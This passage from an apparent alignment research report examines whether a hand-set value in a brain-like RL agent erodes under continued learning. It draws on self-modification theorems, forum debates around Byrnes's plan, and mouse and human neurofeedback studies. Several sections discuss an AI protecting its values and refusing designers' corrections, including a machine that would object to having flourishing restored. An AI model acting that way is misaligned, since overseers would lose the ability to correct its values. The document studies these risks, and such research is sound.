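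*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain by its current standards. Everitt and colleagues proved that every best policy essentially keeps the goal for agents that meet their two conditions. Earlier work had established only that at least one best policy does.

Neither result directly covers whether learning erodes a hand-set value. In the model Everitt and colleagues used, the utility function changes only when the agent selects a new one. They note that ordinary learning methods such as Q-learning do not count as self-modification, even though they change the agent's behaviour. TD updates likewise happen whether or not the machine chooses them. The reasoning applies only to the extent that the machine can predict these updates and choose its experiences accordingly.

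The guarantee also depends on perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε, in a setting where each step is worth between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the value that such an agent loses by changing itself, measured from step t onwards, is

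min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss grows because of discounting. An imperfect agent may accept a change that will do great damage far in the future because the discounted loss is tiny today, but the damage is no longer discounted when it happens. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss doubles about every seven steps and reaches the maximum of 10 after about 67. With γ = 0.99, reaching the maximum takes about 900 steps.

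Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs do not deteriorate in this way, because they never make a change they believe is harmful. Tětek and colleagues assumed that the agent could change itself without limit and that no one could correct it. They do not expect every imperfect agent to do as badly as the worst case. But a real machine will sometimes choose imperfectly, so its designers could not rely on the theorem to keep the value safe.

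### The race between erosion and self-understanding

An AI cannot protect a value from a process it doesn't understand. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accounts for this in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). In his scenario, designers train an AI to value diamonds, which stand in for something more complicated that people care about. They preserve that value until the AI is "reflective and smart and able to manage its own value drift", meaning gradual change in what it values. From then on, the AI rejects plans that would make it care less about diamonds, because they would lead to fewer diamonds.

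Turner expects self-understanding to develop because an agent needs it to predict events. Suppose someone wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby, and their way out of the house takes them past the bag. If they forget that seeing it will make them want some, they will wrongly predict that they will leave without eating any. A machine that learns to predict its own actions must also learn how situations affect its desires, and eventually how rewards change them.

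In *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022), Thane Ruthenis argues that a sufficiently safe goal "should persist forever" if designers instil it before the "sharp left turn", a hypothesised point in training after which an AI's abilities grow very quickly. Ruthenis's reason is that the AI will then understand its situation well enough to protect the goal.

Turner's AI receives reward for reaching diamonds throughout its training, so its value for diamonds grows stronger while it learns about itself. A hand-set value may lack this advantage, because it would shrink during the same period if no reward supported it.

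Suppose the value of flourishing starts at 100, the machine thinks about flourishing 100 times a day, no reward follows, and the learning rate is 0.001. If the machine's strongest other value is 30, flourishing falls below it after about 12 days. A machine that needs a month to understand its own learning would by then care more about something else. Starting the value at 1,000 would extend the 12 days to about 35, because the value falls by a factor of ten every 23 days. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would help much more, extending the 12 days to 120.

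Nobody knows how long a brain-like machine would need to learn to protect its values, but designers could give it more time and help it learn faster. In Byrnes's machine, they could slow the value updates without slowing the machine's study of itself. They could also explain the danger to it. Turner recommends telling an AI about a threat to its values if it already has good ones but might overlook the threat. A machine that knows enough language to have a concept of human flourishing could probably follow an account of TD learning.

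A machine that already understood itself would judge an edit to its values by its old values, and might reject it as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. The edit therefore has to come before the machine can defend its earlier values. Byrnes's plan already depended on making the edit before the machine was willing and able to undermine its designers' plans. Relying on the machine to protect the new value adds a second requirement, that the machine come to understand itself soon after the edit.

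### A value that wears out through use

Even a machine that understands in time that its value will erode may be unable to prevent it. Byrnes can avoid nicotine addiction by giving up one activity that he doesn't yet care about, but to keep an unsupported hand-set value from eroding, the machine would have to stop thinking about flourishing, and then it couldn't promote flourishing.

Rationing those thoughts doesn't solve the problem. If the machine in the example thought about flourishing ten times a day instead of 100, the value would stay above 30 for about 120 days instead of 12. Either way, it would fall below 30 after about 1,200 such thoughts. The machine could save them for the most useful occasions, but the value would not last through a long project that required constant attention to flourishing.

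People sometimes make a dull duty bearable by combining it with a treat, but this wouldn't work for the machine if it already expected the treat. Suppose charging its battery reliably brings a reward of 20 and has a value of 20. If the machine thinks about flourishing while charging, the combined value is 120, with 100 from flourishing and 20 from charging, but the reward is only 20. The prediction error is −100, the same as if it had thought about flourishing alone and received no reward.

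Deliberate avoidance is therefore better at preventing new rival desires than at preserving a value that isn't rewarded. The machine could avoid an activity that it would come to want more than flourishing, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. But to preserve the unrewarded value, it would need some influence over its learning or its rewards.

Byrnes notes that an AGI may have more direct ways to protect its desires than people do, since software is much easier to alter than a brain. But he adds that it may be unable to prevent some changes it wants to prevent. Arbital similarly distinguishes wanting stable preferences from having them. An agent will want them if it cares about consequences and understands how its code affects the world. To have them, it must also be skilled at changing itself without damaging them, or cautious enough not to change itself at all.

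Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on Byrnes's 2023 plan, suggested that the AI's current behaviour might protect its values. Nesov treats that behaviour as an agent distinct from the algorithm that produces it, much as people are distinct from the laws of physics that govern their bodies. If the algorithm tends to drift away from the values expressed in the behaviour, this agent may resist the drift. Nesov was thinking mainly of language models, in which a simulated character can be more purposeful than the network producing it, and claimed only that the agent might sometimes succeed.

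Byrnes replied that behaviour does not reveal motives. A story about a kind character and a story about a cruel one who pretends to be kind could have the same words until page 72. If the cruel character preserved what it cared about, the result would be bad for people. Under Nesov's suggestion, the agent would also still need a way to protect the value, because in Byrnes's machine, good behaviour based on a hand-set value would erode that value if no reward followed.

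### Why people often accept changes in what they want

People do not resist every change in their desires. Byrnes avoids tobacco, but he is happy for marriage and parenthood to change his personality and preferences. He also gives the example of radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they become conservative in old age. Many people who do change over the decades think they have become wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic could call this a rationalisation of a change they could not prevent.

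Byrnes concludes that agents have a strong tendency to protect their desires, but that even smart and ambitious ones won't inevitably do so. A machine may have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek certain changes. For example, if it wanted to be virtuous as well as to promote flourishing, it might welcome an experience that it expected to make it kinder. Someone who discussed the plan with Byrnes thought that people mostly resist a change when they distrust the process behind it, and care less about its size.

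The reader who gave the example of the smelly passage doubted that human examples tell us much about far more capable machines. The reader argued that ordinary people do not pursue their goals hard enough to think of preserving those goals as a strategy. The reader added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had looked for a stable motivation that would not resist correction and found this unexpectedly hard. If the reader is right, a very capable machine would protect its values more consistently than people do.

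*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) reports that larger and more capable language models had less stable preferences in its tests. Much stronger models have since replaced those, and a language model differs greatly from a machine with a separate value function that keeps learning. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that values become stable as soon as an AI becomes more capable.

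### Protecting the wrong values

The argument applies to bad values as well as good ones. Deliberate avoidance is always good from the AI's own point of view, but Byrnes points out that it helps designers if the AI has the desires they want and harms them if it prevents them from correcting bad desires.

A machine that starts protecting its values too late can make their erosion harder to repair. Suppose that by the time the machine understands how it learns, the value it places on flourishing has fallen from 100 to 40, and it values human approval at 150. It would then have more reason to protect its desire for approval than its desire for flourishing. It might even object if the designers tried to restore flourishing to 100, since that would make it pursue approval less.

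Byrnes calls the underlying problem path-dependence. The desires a machine locks in depend on which ones it acquires first, which may depend on details of its training environment or on the random numbers used to initialize it. He considers this a minor danger because people could still make some guesses about the outcome. Designers could at least measure how much of a hand-set value remained, though they could not tell from that measurement alone whether other values had cancelled it.

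A critic of Turner's story pointed out that an agent's strongest desire does not necessarily win when the agent reflects on itself. For example, someone may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet the unease may outlast the enjoyment once they reflect. Setting a very high value on one concept may therefore not be enough to preserve it. Turner lists as a related open question how to make sure that the value of diamonds becomes part of the AI's understanding of itself, so that its other values do not remove it.

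Ruthenis also acknowledges that an AI of roughly human ability may protect its goal badly, because it might misunderstand what it wants and make the misunderstanding permanent. Ruthenis's main evidence that goals can survive a great increase in ability was that human values had survived the development of civilisation. One reader objected that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment and would have run the galaxy terribly by modern standards. Another replied that much of the apparent difference lies in how people pursue shared aims such as safety and prosperity. Ruthenis later became less confident in the original claim, thinking that even two people alive today might arrive at different final goals if each fully worked out what they valued.

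## The case against holding the value fixed

A machine that never updated its values would probably be less capable, and it could not correct a value its designers had got wrong. Losing a hand-set value, which this report has so far counted as damage, may therefore sometimes be useful.

### What planning costs without learned values

If designers set every value except that of human flourishing to zero, the machine has to derive each useful habit by reasoning, which quickly takes a lot of computation. A task with eight steps and ten possible actions at each step can be attempted in 100 million ways, and a machine without learned values might have to evaluate a large share of them. A machine with learned values for how promising each action is needs only 80 comparisons, ten per step. Byrnes compares the learned values of useful steps to a cache, a store of answers that saves repeating a calculation.

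Planning alone does not update an agent's stored values. *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019) gives the example of an agent whose stored value for an action is too high. The agent searches ahead, finds that the action would bring less reward than predicted, and does something else. Because it never takes the action, ordinary learning from experience never corrects the stored value, and the agent may have to reject the same action next time. The researchers therefore also trained the stored values on the results of the search. Byrnes's machine could perhaps learn the value of useful steps in a similar way, from its own plans for flourishing, without any innate reward.

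A planner can still make good use of a value function that has errors. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021) examined one that estimated the distance to a solution in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The standard deviation of its predictions was 2.43, while moving one step closer to the solution raised the value by only 1.34 on average, so a good move could easily look bad. On the way to a solution, the value was lower one step ahead 32% of the time, but lower four steps ahead only 2% of the time, because real progress over four steps usually outweighs the error.

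Looking further ahead helps less when a value is out of date. Suppose the machine still assigns a value of 90 to visiting a laboratory that has stopped doing useful work. A plan that ends there looks good however many steps it has, because the estimate at the end is wrong. According to *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024), search can make poor decisions if it relies too heavily on imperfect values, especially in large and complex environments. An AGI would work in an environment larger and more complex than any puzzle.

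### Means that compete with the end

Byrnes's remedy is to let old values fade while useful habits gain new value from flourishing. This works only if the old values do not fade faster than the machine can replace them. Suppose charging the battery has an old value of 20, the machine charges once a day, and charging leads straight to work on flourishing, which designers hold at 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct new value of charging is 90. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the old value halves every day, the combined value drops below 5 by the fourth day and takes about 25 days to get back to 20. Until then, the machine has to rely on reasoning to get itself to charge. If the old value halves only every 30 days, the combined value never drops below 20.

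Discounting supports Byrnes's expectation that a means will end up with less value than the end it serves. Unreliability lowers the value further. A step that leads to flourishing only half the time, and otherwise to nothing, is worth 45 instead of 90.

This expectation can fail. If charging also brings an innate reward of 20, its value is 20 + 90 = 110, which is higher than the value of flourishing. And if the machine learned the value of a means while thinking without discounting, the means could become as valuable as the end.

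The machine might come to prefer the means to the end because its source code would contain no basic distinction between the two. Byrnes hopes that flourishing will keep a much higher value than anything else and prevail when the machine reflects, but he says it would be enough if the machine still had some good feelings about flourishing.

Continued learning also removes means that have stopped being useful. If the machine gets a new power supply and charging no longer leads to anything of value, the value of charging falls from 90 to about 31 after ten more visits at a learning rate of 0.1. A machine that stopped all value updates once it had good habits would keep the habit of charging. This is a good reason to let the values of means change, even if designers want the end to stay fixed.

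In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes responds to the worry about ability by arguing that designers can probably keep the remaining desires weak enough that they never outweigh the important ones. He concludes that limits on value learning are compatible with very powerful AGI. His conclusion is more plausible if designers scale down the learned values instead of capping them. Dividing by ten turns values of 90 and 81 for two methods into 9 and 8.1, which preserves their order. If values add up and helping people flourish is worth 100, a plan to do so scores 109 with the better method and 108.1 with the worse one, so the machine still picks the better method.

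With the value fixed at 100, every plan that fully involves the concept of flourishing gets the same score, including a plan to read a book about it. The machine can identify which of these plans would help anyone only by using its small learned values or by reasoning carefully about consequences.

### Systems that keep learning after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, make a more general case for continued learning. They criticise the common practice of leaving a trained agent unchanged after release until it performs badly enough to need retraining. A fixed policy worked for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because the rules of Go are fixed and a match is short. A fixed policy is also enough for a checkers program that has provably solved the game, since it has nothing more to learn.

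Most real environments are too complex for an agent to master in advance. Behdin and colleagues argue that if such an agent still receives a reward signal after release, the best version of it never stops learning. They give several reasons why a fixed policy goes out of date. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters what its users like. The world also changes for reasons outside the agent's control, and situations arise that training didn't cover. Finally, the people in charge may change the goal, for instance when regulations or their own priorities change.

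Their best examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers use programmers' responses to update it every 1.5 to 2 hours. This led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021 the ride company Lyft introduced a system that kept updating its estimates of the value of different matches between drivers and passengers. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft's researchers admitted that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust, and they ran extensive experiments before using the system worldwide.

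These results are weaker evidence about Byrnes's machine than they first appear. Freezing an ordinary policy freezes everything the agent has learned about how to act, whereas Byrnes would let his machine keep learning facts. If it learned that a concert ended at ten o'clock, it could send cars to the hall without any change in its values. Lyft's system is a closer comparison because it updates values, but it has no separate world model that could adapt to new facts in place of those updates.

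Behdin and colleagues also judge performance largely by the reward signal or something close to it. A company that wants programmers to accept suggestions can reasonably train on acceptance. Designers who want people to flourish have no such signal, and further training on a poor substitute might make the machine earn more reward while helping people less.

The point about changing goals applies more directly to a hand-set value. People who permanently fixed the value of flourishing might later decide they had chosen the wrong concept. They could edit the machine again only if it let them, and a machine that protected its values would have a reason to refuse.

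### Whether values mature through experience

In the comments below *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, the reader who told Byrnes about children and sweets argued that locking in a value would be a mistake even if the machine remained fully capable. The reader said people often care about crude versions of things because they cannot yet perceive anything better. Someone who cannot tell a genuine smile from a pained one may try to make people happy and only make them smile. With more experience, they can learn to tell the difference and care about happiness itself.

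Byrnes had said that some things simply feel valuable, with no further purpose. The reader said this could mean two things. A child may want sweets and know that he has no further purpose in mind, but nobody can easily know that no future discovery would change the desire. Anyone who claimed to know this, the reader said, would be mistaking their failure to imagine a reason for proof that there isn't one.

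The reader then used an argument for stable values against Byrnes. A machine that judges every change by its present values will reject changes that would damage good values, but also changes that would improve shallow ones. Someone who thinks the moon is a paper circle on the ceiling can easily protect it, and by their standards would be worse off learning to care about a distant rock. In the reader's experience, people who say they value peace and harmony often just avoid conflict, which makes lasting peace harder to reach, and they resist anyone who points this out.

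Byrnes answered by distinguishing several kinds of failure. Designers might attach the value to the wrong concept, the machine's short-term desires might override its long-term ones, or the machine might misjudge how to get what it wants. He did not accept that a desire could be wrong in itself. If one man wants a muscular body and another wants enormous, odd-looking arms, Byrnes might gently call the second man's wish unwise, but he would not call it mistaken.

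The reader doubted that these failures are separate. Suppose someone enjoys a burrito from a dubious stand, is sick for the next four hours, and never wants one from there again. The buyer gave in to a short-term desire, misjudged the consequences, and valued something that turned out not to be worth having. In the reader's view, the buyer acted on a false picture of the burrito that left out most of what was going to happen.

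Byrnes's deeper reason for concentrating on present desires was safety. A machine chooses plans using the desires it has at the time. If it wants to wipe out humanity today and releases plagues tomorrow, its regret the day after comes too late. The reader agreed that this would be terrible but was less worried about it. An agent with conflicting desires works against itself, so the reader expected a machine to resolve such conflicts before it became very powerful. The reader also thought an intelligent machine would see that it might value humanity later, and would therefore avoid destroying something it could not replace.

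Neither reply removes the danger. A machine can be perfectly consistent and still pursue something harmful, such as human approval obtained by force. A machine that scores plans by its present values has no reason to preserve people for the sake of values it might acquire later, unless its present values already include keeping its options open.

The reader also predicted that any attempt to load good values into a machine and lock them in would fail. Either the machine would find a way around the lock, or a less restricted machine would outcompete it. Values would then develop anyway, unseen and unplanned. The reader preferred to study how values develop and guide them, as a parent does. The reader lets their daughter eat whatever she likes on Sundays, because she can learn from the result, but doesn't let her play in a busy street.

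Byrnes wanted something similar for an AI that keeps learning its desires. He wanted the process to be finished, or nearly finished, before the AI can do anything large and irreversible. Until then, the AI should either welcome the process or be unable to stop it. Eventually people might trust the AI's desires more than the process that produced them, and could let the AI repair that process. But Byrnes did not know how to make an AI welcome changes to its desires. His 2023 plan avoided the question by editing the AI once and then leaving its desires mostly alone.

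Whether experience corrects a value well depends largely on the source of the feedback. A child who feels sick after too many sweets learns from a body that evolved to detect some kinds of harm. A machine rewarded for a growing bank balance would learn from the balance. If the value it placed on flourishing gradually fell to zero because flourishing did not raise the balance, that value would have changed through experience, but few people would call the change maturing. The reader's argument therefore supports leaving room for correction, but not trusting whatever reward function the machine has.

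### A fixed value on a shifting concept

Byrnes's own main objection to fixed values is that the concepts they are attached to change, which leaves the values on what he calls "shifting sand". He describes human flourishing as a fuzzy bundle of associations, which change as a machine learns and thinks more about the world.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any change in the value. Suppose the value on flourishing is 100, and the machine measures how well a situation matches flourishing by two associations, comfort and freedom, each weighted 0.5. A pleasant town with 0.8 of each matches at 0.8, so it scores 80. Life in a sealed room, with a comfort of 1 and a freedom of 0, scores 50. Now suppose that years of further learning shift the weights to 0.9 for comfort and 0.1 for freedom. The town still scores 80, but the sealed room scores 90. Designers who checked only the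 value on flourishing would miss this change, because the value would still be 100.

New situations can cause problems even if the weights do not change. Comfort and freedom usually go together in the lives the machine has observed, so it has never had to choose between them. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to be helpful and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some of what people mean by helping and conflict with the rest. He expects new technology to create much stranger cases.

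People handle such cases by thinking about the new possibility from different angles and noticing how they feel about it, which in Byrnes's terms means repeatedly consulting their innate social reactions. He does not know what a machine with a fixed value would do, since that depends on its code. It might form a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every option and do nothing until other machines outcompeted it. Or it might drop the confused concept and build new ones, which would start with a neutral value and leave it indifferent to people.

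Byrnes thinks an illusion makes this danger easy to overlook. Many words largely mean "good" or "bad" with some description added. For example, an ingredient "seasons" a dish if we want it there and "contaminates" it if we don't. "Human flourishing" is also largely a word for what is good, so when people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they mostly check whether it seems good to them. Their answers therefore agree with their values, and the concept appears to work well in every new situation because people apply their own moral judgement each time.

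A machine could learn the same concept without having the reactions that people consult when they use it. Byrnes therefore expects it to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant. Designers could give the machine human-like social instincts, but he regards that as a different plan. Innate reward would then keep correcting the machine's values, which a fixed value prevents.

One possible solution is to choose a concept precise enough to survive any change in the machine's understanding. Byrnes considers this line of research "not obviously doomed" but knows of no concept that would work. Such a concept would have to stay precise in every future the machine could bring about, be safe for a powerful machine to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from rogue AGIs.

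A machine could also ask people what to do in unclear cases. Byrnes points out that the wish to ask is also a learned concept with unclear cases. The machine would have to decide what to do if its supervisor was drunk or dead, and whether it had asked a leading question.

Some researchers expect a machine with a shifted concept to wipe out humanity. Others expect it to go wrong gradually, or to produce a future that is good but much less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failure, partly because he thinks many common-sense ideas about what is good rest on confused concepts that a better understanding of the world would destroy. He admits he has no crisp argument for this.

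### How well language models judge new cases

Language models are the main evidence on the other side. One reader of the 2023 plan suggested that a system could learn abstract concepts such as human flourishing fairly easily, even from text alone. Byrnes also expected the objection that language models give fine answers when asked whether some bizarre science-fiction scenario is an example of human flourishing, and he cited an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge for it.

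He replied that such scenarios are not really new to the model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly new situation would be more like the modern world to an ancient Egyptian.

One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* was not convinced, and argued that Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, could already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions learned from human writing and later training. The reader saw no clear reason to think these intuitions were worse than human instincts, and would rather have a being with the morals of Claude Opus rule the world than a randomly chosen person. Another reader guessed that the model's judgements about the future of the world would be closer than most people's to those Byrnes would reach after a day's reflection.

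This reflects a disagreement about where morality comes from. The reader who praised Claude Opus thought that people learn much of it from culture and by reasoning, and only later come to feel it. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong, so instinct alone had not produced compassion for them. Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from those they admire. He also thought that movements for wider compassion draw on a real innate feeling, since no movement campaigns for something arbitrary, such as trees having an even number of leaves.

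The reader also questioned whether people cope well with truly new moral situations. An ancient Egyptian, for example, might be appalled that modern people don't worship the sun god Ra. The only general solution the reader could think of was to freeze both the values and the concepts they rest on. Byrnes rules this out because an AGI has to keep learning about the world.

Byrnes partly conceded, writing that he might have missed something and might have been thinking about the illusion in the wrong way. He considers today's language models basically fine, mostly because they imitate human writing. But he expects later AIs to learn mainly by reinforcement, with little or no imitation, and he expects competition to favour AIs that are more aggressive and more willing to bend rules.

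The language models show that a system can make good judgements about many unfamiliar cases without a human body or human innate drives. That weakens the claim that a machine needs those drives to apply a concept sensibly. But these models answer people's questions, and their knowledge stays fixed after training. Byrnes's machine would keep changing its concepts for years while searching for whatever best matched one of them, and nobody has tested whether a system's judgement stays good under those conditions.

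His doubts about the plan have grown since 2023, largely because of shifting concepts. In *My AGI safety research*, his December 2025 review of his own work, he writes that the plan has severe problems that may or may not be solvable. He objects that it fits badly with a machine that keeps learning and meeting new situations. He has similar doubts about the alternative of giving an AGI human-like social instincts, because those instincts may produce good behaviour only in agents that think at human speed and live among others of roughly equal power.

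He was still confused about the subject and no longer sure he agreed with everything he had written about it that year. He planned to return to it in 2026, starting from the foundations of ethics if necessary.

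## Do learned values fade in animals and people when reward stops supporting them?

If unsupported values fade in a machine that learns as the brain does, something similar should happen in animals and people. Neuroscientists have attached good or bad feelings to chosen patterns of brain activity, though nobody has written a number directly into an animal's value function, as Byrnes would do with a machine. Psychologists have studied for about a century what happens to a learned response when the reward or punishment behind it ends.

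### A place that became attractive during sleep

The closest analogue of a hand-set value comes from an experiment on mice. In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells* (2015), De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues found one place cell in each mouse, a neuron that fired when the mouse was in one part of an arena. The mouse then slept in its home cage for an hour. Place cells also fire during sleep, and each time the chosen cell fired, a computer stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that mice will work to have stimulated. Each mouse received almost 600 of these artificial rewards without waking.

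After waking, the five mice spent four to five times as much time in that neuron's location as they had before, and reached it sooner. In two other mice the stimulation was not rewarding, and neither developed a preference.

As in Byrnes's plan, the researchers identified a concept (here a place) by its neural activity and made it attractive without changing what the place offered. But they did this by triggering the brain's own reward learning, so they could not control the resulting value. When the mouse woke, it was like an edited machine in that it valued something that brought no reward.

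The preference seems to have weakened within minutes. In the first two one-minute exploration trials, the mice behaved clearly differently from how they had before the sleep session, but in the third and fourth the difference was no longer statistically significant. De Lavilléon and colleagues call this consistent with extinction but warn that it is not proof, since a significant result followed by a non-significant one does not establish a decline. They then let the mice explore freely for 30 minutes to erase any remaining preference. They did not test whether an undisturbed preference would have lasted for days.

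Such a fast decline would fit the earlier calculations, in which a high value leads to frequent visits and each visit corrects the value. In the experiment, the mouse brain also changed the value of a place while the animal was asleep elsewhere, so gating does not prevent this kind of learning during sleep.

### Turning a bad memory into a good one

In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) changed the value of an existing memory in mice. An engram is the physical trace of a memory, here the neurons that had been active during one experience. These neurons produced a light-sensitive protein, so blue light from an implanted fibre could later make them fire.

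While the labelling was switched on, some male mice received four shocks to the feet and others spent two hours with a female. Two days later, each mouse explored a box in which the light came on whenever the mouse entered one end. Mice with labelled shock memories avoided that end, and mice with labelled memories of a female preferred it.

After two more days, the researchers activated the shock memory while each mouse spent 12 minutes with two females. When they tested the mice again two days later, the same light now attracted them. Two days after that test, these mice also froze less in the room where they had received the shocks, although they had not been back there. The opposite switch, from good to bad, also worked.

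The switch worked when the labelled neurons were in the hippocampus but failed when they were in the amygdala. Redondo and colleagues suggest that individual amygdala neurons are wired to drive either fear or reward, while hippocampal neurons represent the setting and can connect to either kind. After the switch, stimulating the hippocampal neurons activated fewer of the amygdala neurons from the first experience. A later review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, cites evidence that the hippocampus encodes what a stimulus is and that other regions determine whether it is good or bad. In one study it describes, the hippocampal activity for each stimulus stayed stable even when conditioning reversed the stimulus's value. This supports an assumption behind Byrnes's plan, that a concept can stay the same while its value changes.

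The last tests came two and four days after the switch, so nobody knows whether the new value would have lasted for months. On the day of the switch, researchers also used light to activate the shock memory in a control group of mice that met no females. Under the simplest update rule, activating a bad memory when nothing bad follows should weaken it, but these mice avoided the light about as much afterwards as before. The tests could have missed a small loss, and the light may have revived the fear along with the memory, but the result counts against very fast fading.

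### Changing what people like and fear

Experiments on people use a gentler method called decoded neurofeedback. A scanner records a person's brain activity, and a program trained on that person's earlier scans estimates what the activity represents. The person earns money for producing a particular pattern, without knowing what the pattern represents.

In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (2016), Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues used this method to change how much people liked certain faces. Participants first rated 400 faces from 1 to 10. Over three days, they saw 15 faces they had rated as neutral and tried to enlarge a disc on a screen in whatever way they could. For 12 people, the disc grew when activity in the cingulate cortex resembled their own pattern for faces they liked. For another 12, it grew when the activity resembled their pattern for faces they disliked.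 The first group came to like the 15 faces more, and the second came to like them less. Ratings of other neutral faces did not change.

Both groups earned about the same amount, so the money alone cannot explain why their ratings moved in opposite directions. The experiment shows that liking for a face can rise or fall without any change in the reward the face brings. But the final ratings came only 20 minutes after the last training session, so they provide no evidence about whether the change lasts.

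Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, weakened a learned fear. They taught 17 people to fear red and green stripes by pairing both with electric shocks. Then, for three days, they paid each person for producing the visual-cortex pattern that went with one of the colours, without showing that colour. The next day, the treated colour caused a smaller sweat response than the untreated one. The effect appeared even though participants produced the pattern only slightly more often than chance, with an estimated likelihood of 59% on the second day and 57% on the third, compared with 50% by chance.

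Before that test, the researchers gave four shocks without warning, which usually revives an old fear. The reduction persisted, but they did not track it beyond that day.

Koizumi and colleagues' procedure resembles a concept-based reward, since the payment depended on a pattern in the brain and not on anything the person did. It is also a problem for the view that a capable agent will protect its own values, because the participants in both experiments did not realise what the training was doing and could not guess afterwards which colour or direction the researchers had chosen. People cannot resist a change in their values that they do not notice, and the same could be true of a machine.

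Researchers have since tried the method as a treatment for animal phobias. Cushing, Lau and colleagues recruited people who feared at least two kinds of animal, treated one of the fears and used the other for comparison. They concluded in *A double blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention* (2024) that the training can reduce signs of threat in the brain and body, but left its effect on real encounters with animals for a larger trial to test. A UCLA project on the same treatment, *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement*, aims, among other things, to compare three amounts of training and measure effects four weeks after training. That later measurement would be much better evidence of whether the effects last.

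*fMRI neurofeedback facilitates anxiety regulation in females with spider phobia* tested a different kind of neurofeedback and did include a long follow-up. Participants learned to lower activity in the insula, a region involved in anxiety. Straight after scanning, they reported somewhat less fear than a control group, but the difference was not significant, and it had disappeared at follow-ups after two weeks and three months. Both groups had become less afraid by then, so this was not simply fading. Participants who had learned to lower insula activity most also improved most in the long run.

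### Extinguished responses that come back

In ordinary extinction, an animal stops responding to a cue after the outcome it predicted stops occurring. A rat that has regularly heard a tone before a shock freezes at the tone, but it stops freezing after the tone sounds many times without a shock. This change in behavior suggests that experience has erased the tone's learned value, but does not establish it.

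The psychologist Mark Bouton has shown that this conclusion is often wrong. *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* (2004), his review, describes several ways an extinguished response can return. It may come back after time has passed (spontaneous recovery), when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened (renewal), or after a few shocks without the tone (reinstatement). If the tone and shock are paired again, the animal also often relearns the response faster than it first learned it.

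Time alone can have a large effect on extinguished fear. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment by Gregory Quirk in which rats waited in their home cages for 0 to 14 days after extinction. The longer they waited, the more fear they showed, although nothing had happened in the meantime to justify it.

In people, a fear that has returned does not necessarily keep growing. *The impact of distal stress on the spontaneous recovery* reports tests on 112 people who, by the end of extinction, no longer distinguished a threatening signal from a safe one. At a later test, they again rated the threatening signal as more frightening and startled more strongly at it, but recovery was no greater after two weeks than after one day. The two signals differed much more in what people expected to happen than in how afraid they felt. In Byrnes's terms, much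 of what came back was therefore a belief held in the world model, and only part was value.

*A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 articles. It reports evidence that recovery differs between healthy people and people with post-traumatic stress disorder, but mixed results for people with anxiety. The amount of an old value that survives extinction therefore probably varies from brain to brain, and a brain-like machine could fall inside or outside that range.

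A memory can also survive when behaviour no longer shows it. Drugs that block protein production can cause amnesia for a learned fear, but *How Fear Memory is Updated* describes how researchers have reversed such amnesia by artificially activating cells they had labelled during the fear training.

Byrnes's additive picture of value can produce both renewal and spontaneous recovery. In the earlier calculation, flourishing settled at 50 and the laboratory at −50, so thoughts of flourishing scored 0 in the laboratory but 50 in a new setting, which is renewal. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* includes a model in which spontaneous recovery happens because the learned inhibition decays over time. If the laboratory's −50 decayed to −25 in the same way, thoughts of flourishing there would score 25 without any new reward.

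A value that returns in new settings may still guide the machine when it matters, but unwanted values could return too. If designers relied on experience to weaken the machine's old desire for approval, that desire might reappear as soon as the machine left the setting where it had learned to ignore approval.

### When an animal treats a change as a new situation

Samuel Gershman and colleagues offer a different explanation of why extinction spares old learning. In their models, an animal groups its experiences by their likely hidden cause. When shocks suddenly stop, the animal may infer that a new cause is at work. It then learns that the tone is safe under the new cause and leaves the old association unchanged.

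Suppose that 90% of tones were once followed by a shock. If the old cause were still at work, the chance of ten tones in a row without a shock would be one in ten billion, so a new cause is a much better explanation. If only 38% of tones had been followed by a shock, as in Koizumi and colleagues' experiment, the chance would be about one in 120. The animal would then have more reason to think the old cause was still at work and to revise what it expects from it.

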